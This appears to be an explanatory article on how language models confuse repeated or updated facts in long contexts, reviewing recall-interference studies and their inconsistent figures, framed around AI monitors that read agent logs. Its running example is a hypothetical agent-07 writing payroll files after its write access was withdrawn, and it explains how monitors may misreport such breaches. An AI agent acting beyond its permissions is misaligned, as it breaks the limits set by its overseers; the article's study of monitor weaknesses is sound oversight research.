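# How language models confuse similar facts in a long context, and what this means for monitoring AI agents

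## What it takes to keep many similar facts apart

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answers a question by reading a stretch of text and predicting what should follow it. That text may hold thousands of facts, and when many of them share one form, the model sometimes attaches a detail to the wrong item, such as by reporting one patient's blood pressure as another's or the morning's reading as the latest. Developers want to use language models to read the records that other AI systems leave, which consist largely of lines that look alike, and to report misconduct.

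Suppose a company runs twelve AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks on its own, and all twelve work in one shared file store. The day's log opens with what each agent may do:

```
09:00  agent-01  may write  /invoices
09:00  agent-02  may read   /invoices
09:01  agent-03  may write  /contracts
09:01  agent-04  may read   /contracts
09:02  agent-05  may write  /payroll
09:02  agent-06  may read   /payroll
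09:03  agent-07  may write  /payroll
09:03  agent-08  may write  /suppliers
09:04  agent-09  may read   /suppliers
09:04  agent-10  may write  /reports
09:05  agent-11  may read   /reports
09:05  agent-12  may write  /backups
11:30  agent-07  may read   /payroll   (write access withdrawn)
14:10  agent-07  wrote      /payroll/march.csv
```

A fourteen-line log records that an administrator took away agent-07's right to change payroll files at 11:30, and that agent-07 changed one at 14:10. A careful person finds the breach in under a minute because the log is so short.

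Suppose a language model is given the log and asked whether agent-07 had permission for the 14:10 write. The log and the question together form the *context*, which is all the text the model has when it answers. Each agent is an *entity*, a thing named in the context, and its permission is an *attribute*, a property the context gives it. The link that the model keeps between the two is a *binding*. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a smaller example, in which Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. The model learned during training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it has to work out from the context that this particular Bob lives there. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model needs bindings whenever a context contains two or more things of the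 same kind.

An ordinary database would handle this by keeping one row per agent and overwriting that row at 11:30. A language model doesn't overwrite earlier text in its context, so at 14:10 the 09:03 line is still there, word for word, alongside the line that cancelled it.

Researchers who test recall usually call a label a *key* and its content a *value*. Here "agent-07's access to /payroll" is a key, and its value is "may write" until 11:30 and "may read" afterwards. A *competitor* is any item in the context that resembles the one asked about. All twelve morning lines are competitors to some degree, and agent-05's line is a close one because it has the same folder and a nearly identical agent name. A *rival value* is a competitor that gives the same key a different value. The only one in the log for this question is the 09:03 line. *Interference* is the loss of accuracy that competitors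 cause.

If the model answers that agent-07 may write to the payroll folder, it has made an *intrusion*, meaning that it has returned a value that appears in the context but belongs elsewhere. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) sort these errors by origin. A same-key intrusion is another value of the same key, such as the one in the 09:03 line, while a cross-key intrusion is a value from a different key, such as agent-05's. They distinguish both from hallucination, in which the value appears nowhere in the context. In this log, both kinds of intrusion produce the same answer, "may write", so nobody could tell from the answer alone which line had caused it, and either would make the 14:10 write look permitted.

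A *transcript* is the ordered record of an agent's messages, its calls to tools such as a file editor, and the results of those calls. A *monitor* is a model that reads transcripts or logs and reports harmful or unauthorised actions.

### How attention divides among similar lines

Current language models find information in their context through a calculation called attention. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it draws information from all the earlier tokens, in proportion to a weight for each. The weights add up to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others.

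Each weight starts as a score. The model computes one list of numbers from the place where it is about to write and another from the earlier token, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. A better match gives a higher score. A function called softmax then turns scores into weights: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that falls on the text holding the right answer as

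```
a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + sum of exp(s_j))
```

where s* is the score of that text, the *evidence*, and the s_j are the scores of everything else. The share a* is the *attention mass* on the evidence.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose each item is a single token, the evidence has a score of 10, and 1,000 items of unrelated filler each have a score of 0. The evidence contributes exp(10), or about 22,026, and each filler item contributes exp(0), or 1. The evidence's share is therefore 22,026 out of 23,026, or about 0.96. If five rivals with a score of 9.5 are added, each contributes about 13,360, for a total of about 66,800, and the evidence's share falls to about 0.25.

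| What surrounds the evidence (score 10) | Share on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler items at score 0 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 filler items | 0.69 |
| 1,000 filler items and one rival at 9.5 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 filler items and five rivals at 9.5 | 0.25 |
| about 68,000 filler items | 0.25 |

By this arithmetic, five close rivals do as much harm as 67,000 extra items of filler. Each filler item still does a little harm. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the relevant token keeps a fixed share only if its lead over the irrelevant tokens grows with the logarithm of their number. In the example above, ten times as much filler would require the evidence score to rise by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

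It also matters whether the rivals carry the same value. If the five carry five different values, each gets a share of about 0.15, and the evidence still has the largest share at 0.25. If all five carry the same value, that value gets 0.74. Permissions in a log take only a few values, so many of the competing lines will carry the same one.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured these score gaps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A model runs many attention calculations in parallel, in units called heads, and the measurements cover the one or two per cent of heads that fetch relevant passages. Passages on the topic of the question but without the answer scored 2 to 3 points below the right passage. Repeated filler sentences such as "The grass is green" scored 7 to 10 points below it. On average, the related passages scored 5.83 points above the filler, so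 a token in a related passage drew about 340 times as much attention weight as a token of filler.

The invented rivals are closer to the evidence than anything in those averages. If the gap were 7.5, which is within the measured range, five of them would leave the evidence with 0.69 instead of 0.25. However, Gao and colleagues' related passages shared only a subject with the question. A line that repeats the key exactly and changes only the value presumably scores higher, but their measurements do not cover that case.

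### Four things that grow together

Suppose the company doubles its fleet to twenty-four agents. The log gets longer, Agent-07's lines move to a different place in it, and more lines resemble the one containing the answer. An auditor who wants to know about every agent now needs twenty-four answers instead of twelve. If the model then makes more mistakes, any of these four changes could be the reason.

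Even in texts built for experiments, the number of conflicting facts can increase with length. Liu filled contexts with statements in the same format as the evidence, choosing their keys at random from 51 nouns. On average, 0.8 statements gave the queried key a rival value in contexts of 512 tokens, compared with 50.5 in contexts of 32,768 tokens. Anyone who plotted accuracy against length alone would have attributed the effect of these rival values to length.

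Each of the four can do harm by itself, so none is safe to ignore.

**Length.** In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short mathematics, coding and general knowledge problems. Performance dropped by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even where models could recite the relevant facts perfectly. It still dropped when the inserted text was only blank space. These problems mostly require some reasoning, but in plain retrieval Liu found that neutral text barely reduced small models' accuracy, while competing statements eliminated most of it.

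**Position.** Older models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the classic test on newer models, putting the one useful document out of twenty in five different positions. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. An auditor might ask for one fact from one document, as this test does, or ask about many items together. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested the second kind of question by giving models 2,000 short items and asking which of two labels was more common. Reordering the same items changed accuracy by at least 40 points in every model, and by about 90 in some.

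**Number of competitors.** *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the number of documents from the effect of context length. The researchers started with questions that each came with twenty Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which held the answer. They removed the other paragraphs step by step, each time padding those that remained with text from their source pages, so that the total length and the positions of the useful facts stayed the same. Most models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though one family, Qwen2, hardly changed. When the extra documents came from random pages instead of related ones, the larger models did better with more of them. This suggests that the harm came from the documents' resemblance to the question, which counting documents alone would not reveal.

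**Number of answers asked for.** Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, kept the text fixed, with 46 keys that each had the same number of successive values, and varied only how many keys the model had to report on. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, got nearly everything right when asked for two current values and less than 5% right when asked for all 46. Asking for a total can cause the same difficulty even though the answer is a single number, because the model has to judge every item before it can add them up. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, found that the number of separate items a model must process in one prompt, called the *instance count*, affects accuracy more than context length does.

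A study supports a claim about interference only if the competitors change while the other three factors are held fixed. Suppose a researcher pads agent-07's transcript with ten thousand lines of unrelated work and finds that a monitor now overlooks the 14:10 write more often. The finding is useful, but it concerns length and perhaps position. It doesn't show whether agent-05's line or the 09:03 line contributed to the failure.

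The four factors are also a slight simplification. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a test also vary how similar the competitors are to the evidence. It counts only "effective" distractors, which have a real chance of scoring close to the evidence. By that measure, a page of permissions might contain forty competitors and a log of a million tokens only three.

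### Earlier values and later values

The term "interference" comes from research on human memory, where psychologists had to separate its effects from the decay of memories over time. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment by McGeoch and McDonald that did this. Participants learned a list of adjectives, then spent a fixed period either resting or learning new material. Although the period was the same for everyone, people forgot more of the first list when the new material resembled it. In language models, the effects of interference can be confused with those of context length in the same way.

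Later experiments mostly use word pairs. A participant studies *knee–bone* in a first list and *knee–bend* in a second, along with control pairs that share no words across the lists. The experimenter then shows *knee* and asks for its partner from one of the lists. If participants recall these partners less well than those in the control pairs, that is a sign of interference. The amount of material can't explain the difference, because every participant studies both kinds of pair in the same two lists.

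Earlier values can disturb recall of the latest one, which is called *proactive interference*. For example, a model asked what agent-07 may do in the payroll folder now might return "may write", the value from 09:03. In *retroactive interference*, later values disturb recall of the first one. Asked what agent-07 could do there when the day began, the model might return "may read", the value from 11:30. An auditor needs to ask both questions, because a write at 10:00 would have been legitimate but the write at 14:10 was not.

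Chattaraj and Raj put both kinds of question to 39 language models over identical sequences of updates. All 39 withstood retroactive interference better than proactive interference, which they describe as the reverse of the usual human result. But in people, the balance between the two depends on when they are tested. Cox and colleagues explain that retroactive interference is stronger immediately after study, and that proactive interference grows over the following hours and days. A model that reads a log and answers at once has no equivalent of that delay.

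## Recall tests in which the same label is updated many times

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people memorise sentences that placed persons in locations, such as a hippie in a park, and then timed how quickly they recognised them. People took longer when they had learned more facts about the same person or place. This is called the fan effect, because the facts fan out from a shared term. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty Is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts et al., 2024) reports a similar effect in language models, where how sure a model was of its answer depended on how many facts shared a term with it. Anderson's facts all stayed true, but in a log a later line can cancel an earlier one, so a model has to find the matching line that still holds.

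Wang and Sun built a test around that difficulty. Each prompt first lists the keys to track, which are categories such as "visual art", "tools" and "landform". A stream of entries follows, each giving one key a new value. For example, visual art is Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat. Entries for different keys are mixed at random, but no key comes twice in a row. At the end, the model has to give the current value of every key. The main experiment used 46 keys and varied the number of values per key from 3 to 400. At 400 values per key, the model reads 18,400 entries, of which 46 are current.

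Finding the right place in the text should not be hard, because the last entry for a key is on average about 46 entries before the end, however long the stream is. Each key's values are all different words, so Wang and Sun could trace a wrong answer to the entry it came from.

They ran the test on 35 models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to one with more than 600 billion, and finished in May 2025. Accuracy fell in every model as updates increased. The decline was roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. On the project's website, Wang gives the example of GPT-4.1, which scored 100% at 2 updates per key, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. Its accuracy fell by 7 points per doubling between 2 and 12 updates and by 11 between 12 and 400, so the decline is not quite log-linear. Larger models declined more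 slowly. Those with 50 to 150 billion parameters started at 100%, and all but one had dropped to 0% by 400 updates.

### Random order and strict order

Wang and Sun also grouped the entries by key, listing all the values of the first key, then all the values of the second, and so on through 46 blocks. Each model's accuracy then stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates and fell abruptly to nearly zero, rather than declining gradually. Larger models in a family handled more updates before the drop. *PI-LLM Bench*, the page where they publish the test under the account name giantfish-fly, places the drop at 50 to 100 updates per key for most models with fewer than about 600 billion parameters. Prompts with that many updates have at most 25,000 tokens, far fewer than these models accept.

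A person would find the blocks easier, because the answer is always the last line of a block. But grouping the updates into blocks also puts the current value of the first key about one forty-sixth of the way into the text, with 45 blocks after it, whereas random order leaves most of the answers near the end. Position may therefore contribute to the collapse as well as rival values, and this experiment cannot separate their effects. An agent log resembles the random stream when sorted by time and the blocks when sorted by agent.

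### What models answer when they are wrong

Wang and Sun describe three stages of error. With few updates, mistakes were rare, and the wrong answer was usually a value from just before the last one. As updates accumulated, the wrong answers came from much further back, and a few had never appeared in the stream. With the most updates, many answers came from the first few values of a key, and invented values became more common. In a later version of the paper, for a 2026 workshop, Wang and Sun treat the bias towards the earliest values as the main feature of the last stage. They add that answers kept shifting towards the start of the stream even after accuracy had fallen nearly to zero.

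If a monitor behaved this way, its mistakes on a log with few updates would be believable, such as reporting the permission an agent had just before the most recent change. On a log with many updates, it would tend to report the permission the agent had at the start of the day. For agent-07, both mistakes give "may write", because its access to the payroll folder has only ever had two values.

### The same text with more questions

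More updates make the text longer, so length could have caused the decline in the main experiment. Wang and Sun tried to rule this out with their fixed-length experiment, in which Llama 4 Maverick managed two keys but not all 46. Each key had 125 values, or 350 in a harder version. Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits recall independently of length.

The length of the text cannot explain that result, because it stayed the same. So did the number of outdated values for each key, which was 124 or 349. Only the number of keys the model had to report grew, so the experiment measures the effect of having to give more answers at least as much as it measures interference. Maverick's near-perfect score when reporting two keys even counts against a simple account of interference, because each key had more than a hundred outdated values in a stream of at least 5,750 entries.

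In a companion experiment, Wang and Sun increased the number of keys in the stream along with the number they asked about, so the model always had to report every key. Accuracy fell along nearly the same curve as in the fixed-length version. With two keys to report and 125 values each, the model did about equally well whether it read 250 entries or, in the fixed-length version, 5,750. The 5,500 entries about other keys apparently made little difference. Accuracy fell because the model had to pick the latest of many values, for one key after another, in a single reply.

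Wang and Sun interpret this as a limited resource, similar to human working memory, which each tracked key partly uses up. A simpler explanation could be that a model giving 46 answers in one reply also has to keep its place in the list, or that each answer adds another line of the same form to its context. Their data don't favour any one of these explanations over the others. Whatever the explanation, the main experiment always required 46 answers, so its low scores measure how well a model recites a whole table. They may exaggerate the risk of error when a model answers one question about one agent.

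*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tests recall with a single question that needs only a one-word answer. Each prompt updates one attribute of one person, such as mood or occupation, up to 96 times, and even the longest prompt has only a few hundred tokens. The paper tests three open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher up to 32 updates and dropped to 81.0% at 64. Mistral-7B had already dropped to 44.0% at 16 updates, and Phi-3.5-mini to 61.8% at 8. Rival values can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even with a single question and a very short text, at least in small models.

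Their study mainly aimed to test compression. Developers often store each of a model's parameters with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. At 4 bits, Qwen's accuracy at 64 updates dropped from 81.0% to 68.3%, although its average over all the tests fell by only about one point. All three models lost accuracy in this way when the values were words. When the values were numbers, such as temperatures or stock prices, compression did not consistently lower accuracy, though more updates still did. A company that chose a compressed model as a cheap monitor could miss this weakness if it looked only at general benchmark scores.

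### Longer values

In another experiment, Wang and Sun fixed the number of updates at 20 per key and lengthened the values by joining words, as in "SeascapeGraffitiCeramics". With ten words per value, every model scored below 40%. With forty, nearly all scored close to zero, and the best, Grok-3 beta, scored about 10%. Accuracy fell more steeply than it did with extra updates or extra keys. Wang and Sun take this decline as further evidence that all these loads draw on one shared capacity, and they compare it to the difficulty people have remembering lists of long words.

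The scoring could also explain this result, because an answer counts only if every word is right. Suppose a model gets each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get ten words right 35% of the time and forty words right 1.5% of the time, even if it hasn't run out of any capacity. A control with only one long value per key would measure how much of the loss comes from copying errors alone, but the published versions of the test use 20 or 4 updates per key.

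### Telling the model to ignore old entries

People can deliberately set aside what they no longer need, so Wang and Sun tested whether models can do the same. Late in the stream, they inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a given key. At 100 updates per key, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. It also changed the models' mistakes, which now clustered on the values just before the instruction, as though it had drawn attention to the entries the models were supposed to forget.

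Other wordings did no better. Wang and Sun tried telling the model to pay close attention to the updates that followed, and announcing that a new session was beginning. They also asked the model to work out which part of the text mattered before answering. Models correctly replied that it was the end, but then made as many mistakes as before. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four pairs. In the fourth pair the reasoning model did better, but its ordinary counterpart was the weakest of the four ordinary models. Several reasoning models ran out of space for their intermediate steps at around 100 updates, so Wang and Sun could not test them at the highest numbers of updates.

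Wang and Sun had much more success when they inserted a fake exchange in which the user asked for all the current values, the assistant gave made-up answers, and the user then started a new task with the remaining updates. With this exchange in place, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. The model seems to have treated everything before the exchange as part of a finished task. An auditor could rarely use such a reset, because it makes the whole earlier record harder to recall, including facts that still hold. Training may be more selective, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) pursues a method that helps a model disregard overwritten values.

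### The first value against the latest

Wang and Sun asked only for the latest value. *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026, revised version) compares recall of the first and latest values at different numbers of updates. The model reads an initial value for each of 46 categories and then between 3 and 300 updates per category, interleaved at random. The paper gives separate averages for six reasoning models and 33 others, which combine as follows.

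| Updates per key | First value correct | Latest value correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 93.7% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 45.4% |
| 100 | 72.9% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 45.5% | 8.4% |
| 300 | 24.6% | 2.9% |

After three updates, the average model recalls the first and latest values equally well. A gap appears at ten updates, and by 100 the average model gets the first value right nearly three times in four but the latest less than one time in ten. If an agent's permissions change three times in a day, the top row applies, where most models made few mistakes. Job statuses, account balances and sensor readings can easily change often enough for the lower rows to apply.

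When models got the latest value wrong, 56.1% of the errors were same-key intrusions. In another 42.5%, the model returned no value for the key. Cross-key intrusions made up only 0.7%, so models hardly ever gave one category's value to another in these streams. But the categories were easy to tell apart, since "hammer" is clearly not a kind of visual art. In a permissions log, all agents share the same few possible values and the keys look alike, so this low rate may not hold there.

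Errors rarely came with a warning. Chattaraj and Raj found explicit refusals, such as a statement that the text did not determine the answer, in 8.6% of the cases where a model returned no latest value, or about 4% of all latest-value errors. They found no explicit refusals for first values.

Both pairs of researchers condense each model's results into an endurance score, the area under its accuracy curve when the number of updates is on a logarithmic scale. Wang and Sun's version runs from 0 to 1. Chattaraj and Raj calculate theirs as

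```
score = sum of  (A1 + A2)/2 × [log10(L2 + 1) − log10(L1 + 1)]
```

where L1 and L2 are neighbouring numbers of updates and A1 and A2 are the accuracies there, in per cent. A perfect model would score 187.7. The logarithm gives most of the weight to light loads, with the stretch from 3 to 50 updates contributing 59% of the maximum and the stretch from 200 to 300 only 9%. A sudden collapse at a high load therefore barely shows. When compression cost Qwen 13 points of accuracy at 64 updates, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati found that its endurance score fell by only 1.8%.

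Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, came closest to balance, with 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest ones. At 300 updates it still gave 71.7% of the latest values correctly, while the other 38 models averaged about 1%. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention inherently favours early tokens, but they did not measure attention. Claude Opus 4.5's result also makes it harder to treat the weakness in recalling latest values as unavoidable.

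At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones. It was perfect at three updates and got nothing right from ten onwards. All six reasoning models scored exactly 0% on latest values at every load of 50 or more updates. This is worse than chance, since a model that picked at random among a key's 50 updates would get about one of the 46 answers right. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning strengthens the influence of early values. But in their one published example, o1 returned update 176 of 300, from the middle of the stream. A fault in the prompts or scoring could also produce these zeros, and the reasoning models Wang and Sun tested showed no such collapse relative to their non-reasoning versions.

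### Figures that do not fit together

The revised paper has other inconsistencies that make its details less reliable. Its main text lists the ten models with the highest and lowest first-value scores, but five of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) are missing from the appendix's full list of 39. For Llama-3.2-3B, the main text gives 82% at 3 updates and 4% at 300. The appendix gives 0% and 76.1%, which would mean that the model failed the easiest version of the test and passed the hardest. The model's endurance score of 113.6 follows from the appendix figures.

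GPT-5's listed score, by contrast, is higher than its results in the appendix imply. The appendix shows its first-value accuracy dropping to 38.4% at 300 updates, which would give a score of 180.7. The listed score of 186.4 would require about 100% accuracy at 300 updates. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also share a first-value score of exactly 162.5, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The headline average for first values at 300 updates also differs slightly, from 27.4% in the main text to 24.6% when calculated from the breakdown.

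Chattaraj and Raj describe 50 to 70 values per category, which is too few for 300 different updates. Either the values repeated or they had numbers to tell them apart, and o1's answer in the published example, "neo pop 176", suggests they were numbered. If so, the task differs from Wang and Sun's, which used plain words, because a model could compare the numbers.

The latest-value scores seem more reliable, since those for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o1 and o3 all follow from the accuracies in the appendix. Wang and Sun and Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati also support the broad finding that old values interfere with recall of the latest one. The exact ranking of models on first values is much less trustworthy.

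### Does a larger model do better?

The two main studies disagree about whether model size helps with recalling the latest value. Wang and Sun found that size class and maximum context length together explained 26% of the variation in endurance scores (R² = 0.26), but only size had a detectable effect. In the workshop version, size and score had a rank correlation of 0.67 among 19 models with similar context limits. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained only 6% of the variation in latest-value scores, which could easily be chance, but 49% of the variation in first-value scores. They infer that the two kinds of recall depend on different mechanisms, and that extra capacity improves only recall of the first value.

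Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and the estimates of their size. Companies rarely disclose how large their models are, so Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate. They entered GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano all at 1,760 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano at 2,500 billion, the same as GPT-5, although the names suggest that the mini and nano models are smaller than the full versions. They also included the six reasoning models, most of which they assumed to be huge and all of which scored poorly at recalling the latest values. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of their analysis.

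These choices greatly affect the result. The sizes and scores in Chattaraj and Raj's appendix reproduce their 6% when size is on a logarithmic scale. The figure rises to about 15% without the reasoning models, and to about 31%, slightly above Wang and Sun's, when the two "nano" models are also left out. Dropping the most doubtful estimates by hand doesn't settle whether size helps with the latest value, but it shows that the 6% is weak evidence against the idea. If size does help, one of the main arguments for two separate mechanisms no longer holds.

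Wang and Sun's own figure has a similar weakness. They write that they restricted the analysis to open models, but it covers 30 models, the same as the total number of open and closed non-reasoning models they tested. Some of their size classes are therefore probably guesses too. Size is also clearly not the only factor, since GPT-4.1-mini had a higher endurance score than GPT-4.1.

### Old values or invented ones?

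The studies also disagree about how often models invent answers at the heaviest loads. Wang and Sun found that answers that had never appeared in the stream became increasingly common. Chattaraj and Raj found that such answers made up under 1% of errors, and that their share of first-value errors fell from 4.5% at the lightest loads to 0.1% at the heaviest. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati tested one key with at most 96 updates and found that 2,007 of 2,009 errors in the uncompressed models were older values of the same key.

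Part of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the answers. Chattaraj and Raj have separate categories for values from another key and for cut-off or recombined values, while Wang and Sun put all values outside the update history in one category. All these counts probably also miss some guessing. Once a stream has used most of the familiar words in a category such as fruits or tools, a model that guesses from that category will often name a word that did appear, and the researchers will count the guess as an intrusion.

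An auditor could catch an invented permission by searching the log for it, but the same search would not catch an outdated permission, because that permission does appear in the log.

The studies also differ on which old values intrude at light loads. Wang and Sun found mostly values just before the latest one, whereas Chattaraj and Raj, at three updates, found mostly the earliest. Across all of Chattaraj and Raj's data, the first value made up 14% of the intrusions on latest-value questions.

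### Newer models

Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's study is the most recent of the three, but they tested small models that were not new at the time. On *PI-LLM Bench*, giantfish-fly reports that GPT-5 and Grok-4 show the same decline as earlier models, but gives no separate figures for them. The strongest evidence about newer models is still Claude Opus 4.5's encouraging result. No published run of the test appears to cover the leading models of mid or late 2026, so the averages above describe an older generation.

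### The comparison with people

Wang and Sun contrast the steady decline in models with human memory, which they say levels off, so that after a certain point further outdated items barely worsen recall. They write that they compared models with people on the same task, and their dataset page reports human accuracy of over 99%. That page refers readers to the paper for the exact human results, but the paper doesn't include them.

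The evidence cited for the levelling-off comes from *Updating of working memory* (Oberauer and Vockenberg, 2009). Its participants remembered several letters or spatial patterns, each in its own position, and replaced them with new ones up to 20 times per trial. That is a far lighter load than 46 keys with 400 values each.

Other research suggests why people might level off. According to *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?*, interference in people builds up over about four or five rounds of similar material and comes mainly from the last three or four. In Wang and Sun's models, by contrast, the oldest values came to dominate as the load rose.

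People also confuse outdated items with current ones, however. *Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction* describes a task in which participants see four words, then five more, and must recall a word from the second group when given its category. If the first group also contained a word from that category, people recall the right word less often and the outdated one more often, which is the human equivalent of a same-key intrusion. *When Load is Low, Working Memory is Shielded From Long-Term Memory’s Influence* adds that people resist interference from older material only while the current items fit within their working memory. A person tracking 46 changing values would far exceed that limit.

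These experiments test people's memory after the material has gone, while a language model still has the whole stream in its context when it answers. A fairer comparison would give people the printed stream and let them look up the last entry for each key. They would be slow but probably almost always right. The project's website invites visitors to try something similar. An auditor with the log open can also look entries up. Wang and Sun give a figure of over 99% for people, but don't say whether they could look back at the stream or how long it was.

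## Is it the length or the number of similar items?

Wang and Sun kept the text fixed but asked for more answers, so their test could not isolate the effect of similar items. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and changed only the text surrounding the answer, keeping the length, the question and the answer's position fixed.

### The secret code of the river

Every context contains one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", which can stand anywhere in the text. At the end comes a question about the river's code and the opening words of the answer. Liu then measures how probable the model finds the right number as the continuation. Each trial puts the same sentence and question into four contexts:

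- a short one with nothing else in it;
- a neutral one, filled up with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence;
- a competing one, filled up with other secret-code sentences;
- a masked one, where the filler takes up its usual space but the model cannot attend to it.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral filler stayed between 96% and 100% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences at the same lengths, it fell to between 11% and 21%. Liu tested the other four models with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens. The filler barely lowered accuracy for three of them, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

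Most of the competing sentences gave the code of something else, such as a mountain, and shared only their format with the evidence. A few happened to name the river and gave it a different code, or rival value. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when there was no rival value, and 25% to 52% of the time when there was at least one.

A 512-token context holds about forty code sentences, and nearly half of these contexts had no rival value. Forty sentences in exactly the same format therefore did almost no harm as long as none of them mentioned the river. Liu also added up to five sentences that had the same format but never contained the key. The number of added sentences explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the models' losses.

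For the log with twelve agents, this suggests that the other agents' lines matter far less than the cancelled 09:03 line about agent-07. But Liu could not measure what hundreds of same-format sentences do by themselves, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival value. Also, "river" is easier to tell from "mountain" than agent-05 is from agent-07. Ghaffari and colleagues came closer to the case of the agent log by keeping a context at 300 records and, in one version, including people who shared a surname with the person in question. They interpreted the results as support for counting only close competitors.

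### A question with more than one answer

Liu expresses the loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the right number's probability fell. A loss of 0.69 means the number became half as probable, and a loss of 2.3 means it became a tenth as probable. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss rose with the number of rival values. The last column is not from Liu. It shows the loss for a model that assigned equal probability to every code the text gives for the river.

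| Rival values | Measured loss | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | 1.95 or more |

The even split matters because Liu's task has no rule for choosing between two codes. If one sentence gives the river the code 4821 and another gives it 7390, even a perfect reader can only guess which one Liu will count as correct. Wang and Sun, by contrast, told their models to report the latest value, so a careful reader could always find the right answer.

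The measured losses are about twice what a model would get by splitting its probability evenly among the candidate values, but a model that guesses confidently would also have losses this high. If a model picks one of two codes at random and gives it a probability of 93%, leaving 7% for the other, its average loss is 1.37, the same as the measured value for one rival. The first rival value may therefore have done no harm beyond making the question ambiguous. With many rivals, the models did slightly better than guessing. At 8,000 tokens, with about thirteen rival values, their accuracy was at least 11%, while a random choice would be right about 7% of the time.

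This weakens one half of the study. The experiment shows that contradictory statements stop a small model from giving the number the experimenter had in mind, but not that models confuse old and current values when the text makes clear which is which. The update tests are still better evidence for that. The study's other finding, that neutral text and same-format sentences about other things did almost no harm, still holds because neither makes the question ambiguous.

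The abstract also overstates the effect of one rival. According to the abstract, "a single statement" multiplies the loss by 9 to 110, but those ratios compare contexts without rivals to contexts with at least one, and many of these had several. The table's figures for exactly one rival give a factor of about 45.

### Attention as a predictor

In every trial, Liu measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, using the eight heads that attended to it most in the short context. Depending on the model, this share was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short context and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing filler. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss within each model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. The relation also had a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share fell to about 0.35, after which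 its loss rose steeply.

That comparison could show little effect of length, since the contexts ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Liu repeated it on two models with contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where attention explained about a third of the variance and length explained 2% to 3%. On a third model, with contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, attention explained 45% and length 18%. In contexts without rival values, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so it mostly predicts failures caused by rival values.

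Low attention may not be what causes those failures. Liu measured attention and loss in the same run and never changed one to see whether the other changed. A model might attend less to the right code because it has already settled on the wrong one. All these figures also come from one artificial task and from models far smaller than any a company would choose as a monitor.

### Losses with nothing to distract

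Du and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about length. Given inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite word for word 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. But its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

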